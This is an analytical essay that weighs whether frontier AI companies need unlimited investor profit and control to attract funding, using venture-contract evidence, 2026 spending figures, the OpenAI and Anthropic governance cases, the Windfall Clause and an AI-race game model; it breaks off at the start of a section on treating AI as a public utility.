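# Does frontier AI need private control to get funded? The incentive argument and the evidence

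## The argument, its premises and the money at stake

Frontier AI refers to the most capable current general-purpose AI models. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build most of these models, and whoever controls the companies decides what to build, how fast, and with which safeguards. Critics want to limit that control, for instance by capping investors' profits or having a board that answers to someone other than the shareholders. Two of the companies have tried such limits themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, capped what its early investors could earn, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave trustees with no financial stake the power to elect most of its directors.

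The incentive argument defends private control against such limits. Its defenders say that advanced AI could bring enormous benefits but costs far more than donors or governments will pay. The money has to come from private investors and the work from founders, and both could use their money and time elsewhere. Investors risk losing everything they put in because a success might repay them many times over, and they want votes or vetoes so that nobody wastes or gives away what they have paid for. Founders want a say over the thing they spend years building. If profit or control is limited, the defenders argue, the money and talent will go elsewhere. The technology will then arrive late or never, and the public will lose more from that than it gains from the limit.

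OpenAI (2024) made a version of this case in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, when its board was considering a more ordinary corporate form. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, which came to $137 million in cash plus computing credits and discounts. By 2019 it thought it would need to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors were not going to supply that much, so it took on investors and capped their profits. Five years later its rivals were investing hundreds of billions, and investors, OpenAI wrote, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI wanted the change, so its account of what investors would accept is some evidence for the argument, but hardly independent.

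The legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026) gives a fuller and more detached version of the argument in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. He sets two conditions for any company structure meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. It has to change what the company does, and it must not weaken the company's ability to raise money and hire people so badly that the "drag on innovation" harms society more than the safeguard helps it. Weiss doubts that the best-known structures meet either condition. If trustees and profit caps do little to make AI safer, even a modest loss of investment would outweigh their benefit. He expects the loss to vary between companies, since investors may accept terms from star founders that would make it much harder for an average startup to raise money.

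### Four premises and a conclusion

Laid out step by step, the argument looks like this:

Premise 1 (the value premise): Frontier AI is worth having at roughly the scale and pace that investors now finance.

Premise 2 (the source premise): Only private investors will supply the money.

Premise 3 (the return premise): Private investors will pay only if nobody limits their returns.

Premise 4 (the control premise): Private investors, or the founders they back, will take part only if they hold control rights.

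The argument's conclusion is that limits on private control, whether on owners' profits or on their power to decide, would do society more harm than good.

The full conclusion needs all four premises. If frontier AI at the present pace is not worth its costs and dangers, a limit that slows the spending does no harm and may do some good. If governments or foundations would replace private investors who withdrew, little would change except who pays. If investors would accept a ceiling on their profits, the ceiling would not reduce funding. If investors and founders would take part without holding the votes, someone else can hold them. A defender who loses only the return premise can still hold the narrower but respectable position that profits may have a ceiling so long as the owners stay in charge.

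The word "only" makes these premises look like matters of yes or no, which they are not. Some investors would leave at a mild limit and others would stay through a severe one. A government might replace a tenth of the missing money, or half of it. Roughly speaking, the cost of a limit is a product of three quantities:

cost = private investment lost × share that nobody replaces × net benefit to society per missing dollar

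If a limit drives away $20 of $100 in planned spending and public money replaces $5, $15 is missing. If each missing dollar would have brought society $1.10 of benefits, the net loss is $1.50; if it would have brought $3, the net loss is $30. If it would have brought only 80 cents, because the last data centres were wasteful or the haste was dangerous, society comes out $3 ahead. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how each premise can be partly true while the net loss stays small enough for a useful limit to justify. The result depends on the value of the dollars the limit removes, which may differ greatly from the average.

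### Votes and money in a small company

The return premise and the control premise concern things that a share usually combines. Suppose a founder and an outside investor start a hearing-aid company with 100 shares. The founder takes 60 in exchange for the design and labour, and the investor pays $400,000 for the other 40. Each share carries one vote and a hundredth of whatever the company earns or sells for.

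Shareholders in a typical corporation elect a board of directors, which oversees the company, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The founder can therefore use their 60 votes to choose the board. This is a control right, the power to decide what a company does or to choose and remove the people who decide. The investor's right to 40% of the proceeds is a claim on returns. If a buyer later pays $2 million for the company, the investor receives $800,000.

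The founder and investor can separate the rights in this bundle in several ways. They could strip the investor's shares of their votes, and the investor would still receive the $800,000. They could replace those votes with a veto over any sale, which is a small control right with no claim on the money. They could issue one special share to a patients' charity, with the power to elect the board but no claim on the profits. The charity would then run the company, while the founder and investor would still split the money 60 to 40. Or they could cap the investor's proceeds at twice the original investment. The cap would change nothing at a sale price of $2 million, since $800,000 is exactly double the investment, but at $5 million it would cut the investor's proceeds from $2 million to $800,000. The investor would keep all 40 votes in either case.

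People can influence a company without formal rights over it, which complicates any test of the control premise. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full formal control in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The Harvard chapter's term for staff and partners with large stakes in future profits is "superstakeholders". Weiss makes a related point that investors can put pressure on a company that depends on their money or computers. An investor who accepts non-voting shares may therefore still have influence.

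### Required return and rent

How much a limit on profits reduces investment depends on how much profit investors need. Suppose a project costs 100, and investors could expect to earn 10% on other projects of equal risk. Their required return, the lowest expected return at which they will invest, is then 10%, so they need to expect at least 110 back. If the expected payoff is 150, the extra 40 is rent, which is profit beyond what they need to invest. They would still invest if a tax or a cap lowered the expected payoff by 30, to 120, but would put their money elsewhere if it lowered the payoff by 50, to 100.

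The effect of a profit cap depends on how risky the project is. An expected payoff of 150 might be a near-certain 150, in which case a cap of ten times the stake would change nothing. It might also be a one-in-ten chance of 1,500 and otherwise nothing. A cap of twelve times the stake would then lower the expected payoff to 120, and the project would still go ahead. A cap of ten times would lower it to 100, which is less than 110, so the project would lose its investors even though the cap sounds generous.

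The same limit affects projects differently depending on their rent. If three projects each cost 100 and have expected payoffs of 150, 125 and 112, with rents of 40, 15 and 2, a levy that takes 10 from each expected payoff stops only the third. The return premise is therefore a claim that frontier AI offers investors little or no rent, at least on the projects that society would miss. That is hard to check directly, because nobody outside the companies knows the expected payoffs and even the companies' own figures are mostly guesses.

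### Investors and founders

The control premise covers both outside investors and founders, who want control for different reasons. According to Weiss, outside investors want it because founders know far more than they do about the technology and about their own abilities. A board seat lets investors monitor the company, and a veto protects them against a founder's self-dealing or honest mistakes. Venture capitalists, who back young companies, particularly want a say over when and to whom the company is sold, since that is when they get their money back. Weiss expects them to pay less per share if they don't get that say. Founders may hesitate to spend years on a company if trustees can replace them at any time on debatable safety grounds.

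In an ordinary startup, founders and investors compete for the same votes and board seats, and control tends to pass from founders to investors as the company raises more money. A deal in which investors accept little control is therefore evidence against the investor version of the premise, but not against the founder version. Such deals exist, and *When Everyone Wants In* (Goodwin, 2026), a law firm's account of AI financing, describes founders with enough leverage to obtain economic terms that a less competitive market would not have offered them. In the most extreme of these deals, founders keep complete control of the board, which *The new extreme in founder friendly deals complete board control* (Garfinkle, 2025) describes as possible but rare.

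These deals show that founders want control and sometimes have the bargaining power to get it, but not that they need it. A founder who would have done the same work under an independent board receives something very like an economic rent, in the form of power. Supporting the founder version of the argument would require cases in which capable people declined to start or stay with a company because someone else held the votes.

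### Who pays for frontier AI in 2026

The sums have grown far beyond anything OpenAI's early donors could have supplied. After third-quarter results, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion. His company figures, in billions of dollars, show how the plans moved during the year:

| | January | July | October |
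|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The top of the October range is slightly lower because Microsoft was waiting for late deliveries of capacity from other firms, not because it was having second thoughts about spending. The total is roughly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier, according to New York Times reporting that appears in IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

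This total gives a fair idea of the scale of spending on frontier models, but it isn't an exact measure. Capital spending covers buildings, chips, servers and other equipment, and the companies use some of it for other things. For example, Amazon's cloud division, which rents computers to all sorts of customers, accounted for $51.1 billion of the group's $78.7 billion in the third quarter. The total also leaves out researchers' pay and the spending of every other company.

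Most of the money has come from the companies' own earnings. With Oracle, another builder of data centres, the four generated $542.9 billion in cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). To fund this, they cut payouts to shareholders. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in those months, after buying back $66.5 billion in the same months of 2025. When a company spends its own earnings, no new investor has to agree, whereas the incentive argument is about an investor deciding whether to put money in. Managers choose between a data centre and a payout, and shareholders who dislike the choice can sell their shares or, if their votes carry enough weight, vote against the board.

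Strategic partners are another source of funding. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and $10 billion more in the months after ChatGPT's release, while Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic. These partners earn money as suppliers as well as shareholders. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, the company plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's. A cap on the partners' gains from their shares would not limit that income. Adding up the sources of funding could also count some money twice, because money that Google invests in Anthropic may return to Google as revenue and help pay for a data centre.

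AI developers have relied heavily on selling shares and notes that convert into shares. OpenAI had raised more than $185 billion by the time it filed for a stock-market listing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future*. PitchBook, a data provider, estimated that the listings of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns the chatbot Grok) could bring in a further $180–365 billion. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and, as Mowshowitz points out, still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. This suggests that Anthropic could have raised much less and built the same models, although suppliers might not have signed its cloud contracts with a poorer customer. Those contracts are worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

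Borrowing makes up the rest, and the large companies now need outside money more than before. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the same five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and that only Microsoft covered its spending from its own cash. Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone sold $74.4 billion of dollar notes and shares in the two weeks to 6 November, according to Perera (2026) in *AI Semiconductor Monthly*.

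Some investors and lenders are reluctant to fund more spending. PYMNTS Intelligence reports that in Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending at all, and 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre builders to announce a cut within six months. Those builders were meanwhile telling shareholders to expect higher spending in 2027. They could disregard investors' reluctance while their own earnings paid for nearly everything, but a company that has to sell bonds and shares every few weeks needs buyers, who can ask for better terms.

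## The case that investors need both profit and control

The case for giving investors control as well as profit starts from their dependence on whoever runs the company. They pay for shares now and receive money later, if the company earns any.

### Hold-up

Suppose an investor puts 100 into an AI company and can expect 150 back if its directors run it for profit. The company spends the 100 on chips and salaries. Its directors, who own no shares, then shelve the most profitable product because they think it is dangerous. The investor's shares fall to 60, a loss of 40 whether or not the directors are right about the danger. This is an example of hold-up, which means changing the terms against investors after the company has spent their money and they can no longer withdraw it.

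A contract forbidding such decisions would help, but nobody can list every decision a company will face. An investor in 2019 could hardly have written a clause about releasing a chatbot that didn't exist yet. Even a clear promise may be useless if both sides can see the directors broke it but neither can prove it to a judge. Whoever controls the company makes the decisions the contract leaves open, so investors want that power themselves, or at least a say in who has it. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart introduced this way of thinking about control in 1986, and Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton applied it to investors and entrepreneurs in 1992. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) summarises both papers and compares such theories with real contracts.

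Whether the investor in the example pays up depends on how likely a change of course seems. If its probability is p, the investor's expected payoff is

150 × (1 − p) + 60 × p = 150 − 90p

With a required return of 10%, the investor needs to expect at least 110, so p can be at most 40/90, or about 44%. An investor who puts p at 20% expects 132 and will invest without any control, while one who puts it at 50% expects only 105 and will refuse.

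But the founder could still change that investor's mind by offering about 5% more shares for the same 100, which would raise the expected payoff to 110. Similarly, full control would add 18 to the expected payoff of the investor who fears a 20% chance, but that investor might accept a lower share price instead. Most investors will do without control if the founder compensates them enough, so the control premise is strictly true only where the founder can't give up enough shares to make up for the danger.

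The danger an investor will tolerate also depends on what they stand to gain and lose:

| Payoff if run for profit | Payoff after a change of course | Highest chance of a change the investor will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 60 | 9% |
| 150 | 0 | 27% |
| 150 | 60 | 44% |
| 300 | 60 | 79% |

Investors could lose everything. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero, according to Weiss. On the other hand, an investor who expects to triple their money can accept a lot of uncertainty about the directors. Aghion and Bolton reach a similar conclusion in a more general model, where the founder gets something from the company besides money, so the founder's interests may differ from the investor's. If the project is very profitable, or if their interests mostly agree, the founder can keep control and still raise the money.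 With less promising projects, control has to pass to the investor when things go badly, and only the projects that are hardest to finance need an investor in charge throughout.

This is awkward for anyone who argues that frontier AI will be extremely lucrative but that nobody will fund it without control. They can reply that the model is about founders, who lose money along with the investors when profits fall, whereas a trustee with no shares loses nothing. That is fair, but it supports giving control to someone with a financial stake, who need not be the investor.

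Investors can also protect themselves by paying in instalments. Suppose the investor pays 50 now and owes 50 later. If the directors change course before the second payment, the investor recovers 30 from the first and invests the other 50 elsewhere at 10%, ending up with 85 instead of the 60 left after paying everything upfront. The investor can then accept up to a 62% chance of a change, compared with 44% before. A company that needs more money every year has good reason to keep its investors happy, whatever its voting rules.

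### What venture capitalists put in their contracts

Kaplan and Stromberg checked the theories against the actual contracts for 213 investments in 119 young companies by 14 venture capital firms. Most of the deals dated from 1996 to early 1999, and the median commitment was $4.5 million. The venture capitalists in each company held about half of the claim on returns, the founders about 30%, and employees and others the rest. Control was divided differently:

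| | Investors | Founders | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of board seats | 25% | 14% | 61% |
| Majority of votes if managers meet every target | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| Majority of votes if managers miss every target | 69% | 12% | 19% |

Where neither side had a board majority, outsiders approved by both usually held the deciding seats. The second and third rows differ because many contracts shifted control depending on the company's performance. In one deal, the investors gained voting control if earnings fell below an agreed level. In another, they gained a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. One founder could veto a sale for three years, but only while the company achieved at least 80% of its planned revenue and profit.

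Investors could also lose control if the company did well. In 95% of the financings, their special shares turned into ordinary ones if the company listed successfully on the stock market, typically at three times the price they had paid. They then kept their claim on returns but gave up most of their control. Kaplan and Stromberg point out that investors therefore typically kept their special rights until they had tripled their money.

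These contracts give the incentive argument some support. Investors asked for more control when a company had no revenue yet, which is when, in theory, they have most to fear. They also tended to combine votes with other protections instead of trading one for another. Where investors held majorities, companies were more likely to have to meet targets before receiving the rest of the money or before the founders earned their full shares. Nearly all the contracts entitled investors to be paid before founders from whatever was left if the company failed.

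Yet in three-quarters of the financings, investors invested without getting a majority on the board, and in almost a third they would have lacked a majority of votes even if the managers had missed every target. They often had vetoes and could refuse further money, which gave them some power, but they generally accepted much less than control of the company.

The evidence is less clear on what these investors would have refused. Kaplan and Stromberg studied only completed deals, so their data leave out investors who walked away and don't measure how much more investors would have paid for extra votes. The companies were also tiny compared with frontier AI companies. And the investors had a say in choosing the outsiders on the companies' boards, so they didn't face anything like Anthropic's trustees.

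Founders can also hold up investors by threatening to leave once the company depends on them. About 41% of the financings let the company take back some of a founder's shares if the founder left early, and about 70% restricted founders from working for a competitor. These clauses address a risk that votes can't remove, because even a board with the power to dismiss a founder can't make one stay.

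### The wins that pay for the losses

The argument for unlimited profit starts from the fact that most startups disappoint their investors. According to Weiss, venture capitalists count on a few enormous successes to make up for the failures, and they look for companies that could each "return the fund", meaning repay everything the fund has invested. For example, a $500 million fund might put $10 million into each of 50 companies. To return the fund, one company would have to pay back fifty times what the fund put into it. If a cap limits investors to twenty times their investment, the most the fund can get from that company is $200 million. Weiss thinks that investors who work this way may decline to invest in a capped company.

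Protection against losses is a poor substitute for a share of the gains. Investors usually have the right to recover their original stake before founders and employees receive anything. This helps if the company sells for a modest sum, but it doesn't cover the losses on the nine or ten others that failed completely. Weiss notes that even lenders to startups often ask for a right to buy shares, so that gains from the successful companies can make up for unpaid loans.

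The argument is most convincing for small, early stakes. If the same fund put $100 million into one company, a fivefold return would be enough to pay back the whole fund. Investors who bought into OpenAI at the valuation of over $850 billion that NDTV reported in May 2026 would make fifty times their money only if the company were worth more than $42 trillion. They can't be counting on that, so capping their returns at fifty times their investment would cost them almost nothing. A low cap might still put them off, and a high one might discourage the people who would have funded the next OpenAI. But the importance of rare wins hardly explains the hundreds of billions that Amazon or Alphabet spends on data centres from its own earnings.

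Employees are in a similar position to early investors. Startups can pay below-market salaries, Weiss argues, because staff also receive shares that might make them rich. If a cap limits what those shares can be worth, staff may go elsewhere or ask for higher salaries, leaving less money for research. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, is a partial counterexample. He testified in 2026 that Google had offered him as much as $6 million a year not to leave for OpenAI, The Indian Express reports. He went anyway, although OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to give him. The stake he later received was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, but he can't have been relying on that when he joined. Still, he was one unusually committed researcher, and a company that needs thousands of staff may not find enough people like him.

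Another reason to keep profit and control together is that investors who keep their votes but lose their share of the gains may make the company too cautious about anything that costs money now. Suppose an investor's shares are worth 100, and a project would make them worth either 60 or 180 with equal probability. The expected value is 120, so an ordinary shareholder would approve. If a cap limits the investor to 120, the expected value is only 90, and they would reject the project. Weiss makes this point about long-term spending on safety, which a capped investor may oppose even when it would increase the company's value. This is a good reason against capping investors' gains while leaving them in charge, though it can equally be a reason to take away their votes.

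### Founders whose plans nobody else can judge

Hold-up explains why investors might need control. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue that entrepreneurs need control to pursue a vision that others cannot yet assess.

A founder might believe that a new way of training models will make their company worth 300 in five years. The investors can't judge the method and think the company will be worth 100. If someone offers 140 today and the investors have control, they will sell, and a founder who expects this may never start the company. Money won't easily solve this problem as it could solve hold-up, where both sides could agree on the odds and adjust the price. The investors would have to compensate the founder for losing a company the founder values at 300, and they don't believe it is worth nearly that much.

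Weiss gives reasons to think such gaps in knowledge are large. Founders have usually spent months or years on the problem, while directors see the company from a distance, and outsiders can check very little before there is a product. He adds that safety trustees may make expensive mistakes for the same reason. If a founder correctly tells them that a feature is harmless, they may suspect self-interest and block it anyway. But the founder's advantage is in technical knowledge, which isn't always what matters. For software that chooses targets for nuclear missiles, Weiss says, the hard part is knowing whether people could lose control of it. He contrasts this with a program that picks songs, which is easy to understand but might narrow people's tastes in ways an engineer wouldn't notice.

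The argument's main weakness is that control protects bad visions as well as good ones. If the founder in the example is wrong, turning down 140 leaves everyone with a company worth 100 or less, and nobody can tell in advance which founders are right. The argument is also in tension with the one from hold-up, since founders and investors can't both make the final decision. Defenders can answer that the two sides will compromise, as most of those Kaplan and Stromberg studied did, and that both have something to lose. Weiss similarly expects investors who trust a founder to ask for fewer controls. Trustees are different because neither side chose them for their commercial judgement.

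Elon Musk may be an example of a founder who wouldn't take part without control. In the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company said he had left after failing to win majority control, NDTV reports. Musk, who had donated $38 million, accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. If OpenAI is right, the control premise was true of him. He now has a rival company, but OpenAI found other people and far more money than he had donated, so his departure did not prevent the work.

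### What an unusual structure costs

Weiss thinks that when a company gives control to outsiders or caps profits for the public's sake, it discourages founders and staff and can leave investors without a say over its sale. Investors want the power to block a sale that comes too early and at too low a price, and to force the sale of a stagnant company so they can use the money elsewhere.

Some of the drawbacks are more mundane. In 2022, 85% of startups based their founding documents on a template from the American venture capital association, and investors' lawyers know what to expect from it. OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited liability company, which can create tax problems for the pension funds and endowments that put money into venture funds. There are ways around these problems. But venture capitalists look at dozens of companies for each one they back, and Weiss suspects many would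 move on to the next company before hearing the explanation.

He is less worried about public benefit corporations because they work like ordinary companies, except that their directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. They are still rare. He cites a count of 707 investments in such companies between 2013 and 2019, when venture capitalists made about 50,000 investments in total. Few founders may have chosen the form, so the low count doesn't show that investors dislike it.

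Star founders can avoid many of these drawbacks, and Weiss compares the early OpenAI to the 1992 US Olympic basketball team. Kaplan and Stromberg found similar evidence in older contracts, where investors were about 20% less likely to hold a majority of votes if the founders had previously built a company that went public or was sold to a public company.

Anthropic's early fundraising shows how unusual such companies can be. It raised $124 million in 2021, when the median startup at the same stage raised $11 million. It then raised $580 million in 2022, against a median of $23 million, and $450 million in 2023, against a median of $25 million. The first two rounds are less useful as evidence, because known advocates of AI safety led them and Anthropic had not yet announced its trust. The third is more useful, because a conventional venture capital firm led it and the trust was part of the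 deal.

Weiss's warning may well be right for the average startup, but the companies that build frontier models are mostly famous enough to get unusual terms. More troublingly, he suggests that fame may not be enough for long. A founder who can dictate terms when raising $100 million may not be able to when raising $10 billion. As OpenAI's needs grew, its investors gained bargaining power and pushed harder against its structure, and OpenAI itself said the structure made it hard to raise money.

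Weiss doesn't estimate how much investment this would prevent. He reasons from what lawyers and economists know about ordinary startups, and he says that two companies are too few to generalise from. His analysis makes it plausible that unusual structures raise the cost of capital, but a company can pay a little more and still build the same model.

### Microsoft's risk

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the investor's case when he testified in Musk's lawsuit on 11 May 2026. He said he was proud that Microsoft "took the risk when no one else was willing" to back OpenAI, then a fledgling lab, according to The Indian Express. He denied that the investments were donations, said the partnership had a commercial purpose from the start, and told the court that "it has worked out well because we took the risk." Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023, including $2 billion in 2021,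 and NDTV reports that its stake is now worth an estimated $135 billion, roughly ten times as much.

Microsoft could have lost the billion dollars it put into OpenAI in 2019, and a company that expected only modest gains might well have kept its money. But Nadella was speaking for a defendant in the case, and "no one else" can't be true, since donors and a first round of investors had already given OpenAI money. His claim also fits the first $3 billion much better than the $10 billion that followed ChatGPT's success. And Microsoft's tenfold gain may be far more than it would have needed to expect in order to invest.

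The testimony gives less support to the premise that investors need control, because Microsoft invested all this under a profit cap and without a vote on OpenAI's board. Nadella clearly disliked the arrangement when the board dismissed Altman. He said the directors' statement about Altman's lack of candour was not enough for an investor and close partner, and he called their handling of the matter "amateur city". He was also very worried that the staff would leave together. He denied demanding Altman's return, but Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, recalled that he wanted things back as they had been.

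By the morning after Altman's dismissal, according to NDTV, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to hire him and any employees who followed, and was prepared to buy their OpenAI shares. One of OpenAI's founders put the likely cost at about $25 billion. Microsoft could protect its investment without votes because, unlike a pension fund or an ordinary venture capitalist, it could afford to hire most of the company.

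## The case that limited profits and limited control would still attract the money

People who favour limits can point to Microsoft's tenfold gain, which came under a profit cap and without a vote on OpenAI's board. If investors in frontier AI often expect much higher returns than they need to justify investing, a limit could take some of the excess without driving them away.

### Taking only the rent

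An investor who needs to expect 110 but expects 150 will still invest if a limit takes 35 of that. The investor would like to keep the 35 and has every reason to call it indispensable, so complaints about a limit are poor evidence that it would stop investment. A limit that takes only rent, meaning the return above what the investor needs, stops no projects, however much money it raises.

Rent can also make investors willing to accept limits on control. In the hold-up example, an investor who saw a 20% chance that the directors would change course was still willing to invest without any control. But if a cap also lowers that investor's payoff in the good outcome from 150 to 120, the expected payoff falls from 132 to 108 and the investor declines, despite being willing to accept either limit alone. Anyone who wants to limit both profit and control therefore has to show that there is enough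 rent for investors to accept both.

The argument works only if someone can estimate the return investors require, investors trust that the limit won't change, and rivals face the same limit. All three conditions are hard to meet in the AI industry.

An estimate of the required return depends on the chance of success. If success pays enormously and failure pays nothing, an investor who needs an expected return of 10% can accept only these caps:

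| Chance of success | Lowest cap the investor will accept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 times the investment |
| 10% | 11 times |
| 5% | 22 times |
| 1% | 110 times |

A regulator who puts the chance of success at 10% may think a cap of 15 times the investment is generous, while an investor who puts it at 5% refuses to invest. Nobody can measure these chances for a company attempting something new, and they change quickly as the company grows. The regulator can allow for this by setting the cap much too high. Such a cap captures less rent, but that usually harms society less than losing a good project.

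It is hard for investors to trust the limit because a government could tighten it once a company has built its data centres. If they expect 120 under the announced rules but see a 30% chance that the government will later take another 40, their expected payoff is 108, which is too little for them to invest. AI has few settled rules to reassure them. But the companies need new money every year, so a government that wants them to keep building has a reason to keep its word.

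Rivals matter because the return investors require depends on what they could earn elsewhere. If one AI company offers an expected 120 and an equally risky rival offers 150, investors will prefer the rival as long as it has shares to sell. A national law can put all domestic companies under the same limit, but investors can still buy shares abroad. Money that moves from one AI company to another still funds AI. The incentive argument is about total investment in AI, and a limit on a single company could ruin that company while hardly changing the total.

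### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a limit that avoids much of the estimation problem by starting far above ordinary profits. AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. They would promise this before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much. The money would benefit humanity broadly, for example by paying to retrain people who had lost their jobs to automation.

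The proposed rates work like income tax brackets, but the thresholds depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit within the bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

At the present gross world product of about $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe $800 million.

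O'Keefe and colleagues work through a more dramatic case, in 2010 dollars. A company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion that year. They assume that a company signing in 2019 had a 1% chance of such success and would then owe the same sum every year forever. Discounting at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away nearly two-thirds as much in one year. A discount rate of exactly 10% gives an expected cost closer to $1 billion, but that is still small for a company with such prospects.

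The comparison with charity helps explain why directors could lawfully sign, but investors will care more about how much of the windfall they would keep. In the example, the company donates just under 10% of its profit. Even if an investor's whole expected payoff of 150 came from that outcome, about 135 would be left, well above 110. The company would also keep at least half of every extra dollar, so it would always gain by earning more, whereas an investor who has reached a profit cap gains nothing from further profit.

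The clause limits returns but not control. It would probably deter very little investment, though mainly because it takes so little until a company is earning unprecedented sums. The expected cost of signing was also lowest when a windfall seemed unlikely. If the company in the example had a 20% chance of success, that cost would be $13 billion, so companies that might have signed in 2019 could well refuse now.

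Another objection is that a company might hide its profits or break its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting and monitoring would help, but concede that a contract probably can't stop a company that deliberately ignores it. They also accept that taxes might be better overall. But companies can adopt the clause without the support of a political majority, and the money can cross borders.

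### Would companies sign?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to study when companies would gain by signing such a clause. It adds the clause to an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In the model, each company has a random capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, where e, for enmity, is how much a company minds losing to a rival. At an e of 0.5, a company considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster.

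Suppose there are two companies, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. It will do this if winning with so little safety is better than losing:

s − 0.2 > (1 − e) × s

This is true whenever s is greater than 0.2/e. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can therefore choose a safety of at most 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, which leaves at least a 60% chance of disaster.

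Now suppose both companies promise to donate part of the prize. They don't value donations as much as their own profits, but they don't consider them worthless either. Bova and colleagues call this attitude donation enmity, and a value of 0.3 means that a company considers donating the prize 30% as bad as a disaster. The clause makes losing less painful, because part of the prize goes to causes the loser cares about instead of to its rival. The follower has less reason to cut corners, so the leader can afford to be safer. The model's formulas give these results for the example:

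| Share of prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The winner does best by pledging to give away about two-thirds of the prize, which is just enough to make the race completely safe and so guarantee that there is a prize to share.

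The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that companies don't wait for others to go first. Each company then compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 don't yet know who is ahead. Both gain by pledging the entire prize if their donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. Companies will accept the clause at a higher donation enmity when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors or their capabilities are closer.

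The equations in Bova and colleagues' main example imply that the leading company would often want to back out after learning that it leads, although the researchers argue that this would be rare. A leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe without any clause, so it would only lose by donating. This happens 56% of the time if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, as the researchers assume. An early promise would therefore need an enforceable contract.

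The favourable results also assume that every route to a windfall risks disaster, that a disaster hurts all companies equally, and that safety always slows a company down. If the companies consider donated money worthless, the clause doesn't make them any safer.

This last assumption seriously weakens the model as an answer to the incentive argument. An investor in the winning company who cares only about the profit it keeps can expect 0.40 without a clause, 0.34 if the company pledges half the prize, and nothing if it pledges all of it. The model also has no investors deciding whether to invest, since each company's capability is fixed from the start. It shows how already funded companies might race more safely, and its clause limits returns without changing who controls the companies.

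### AI as a public utility

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose limits on whole layers of the AI industry, so domestic rivals would face the same rules. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that a few companies have too much power over businesses that depend on them. For example, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. Lawmakers have long had ways to regulate railways, telephone networks and other companies in a similar position.

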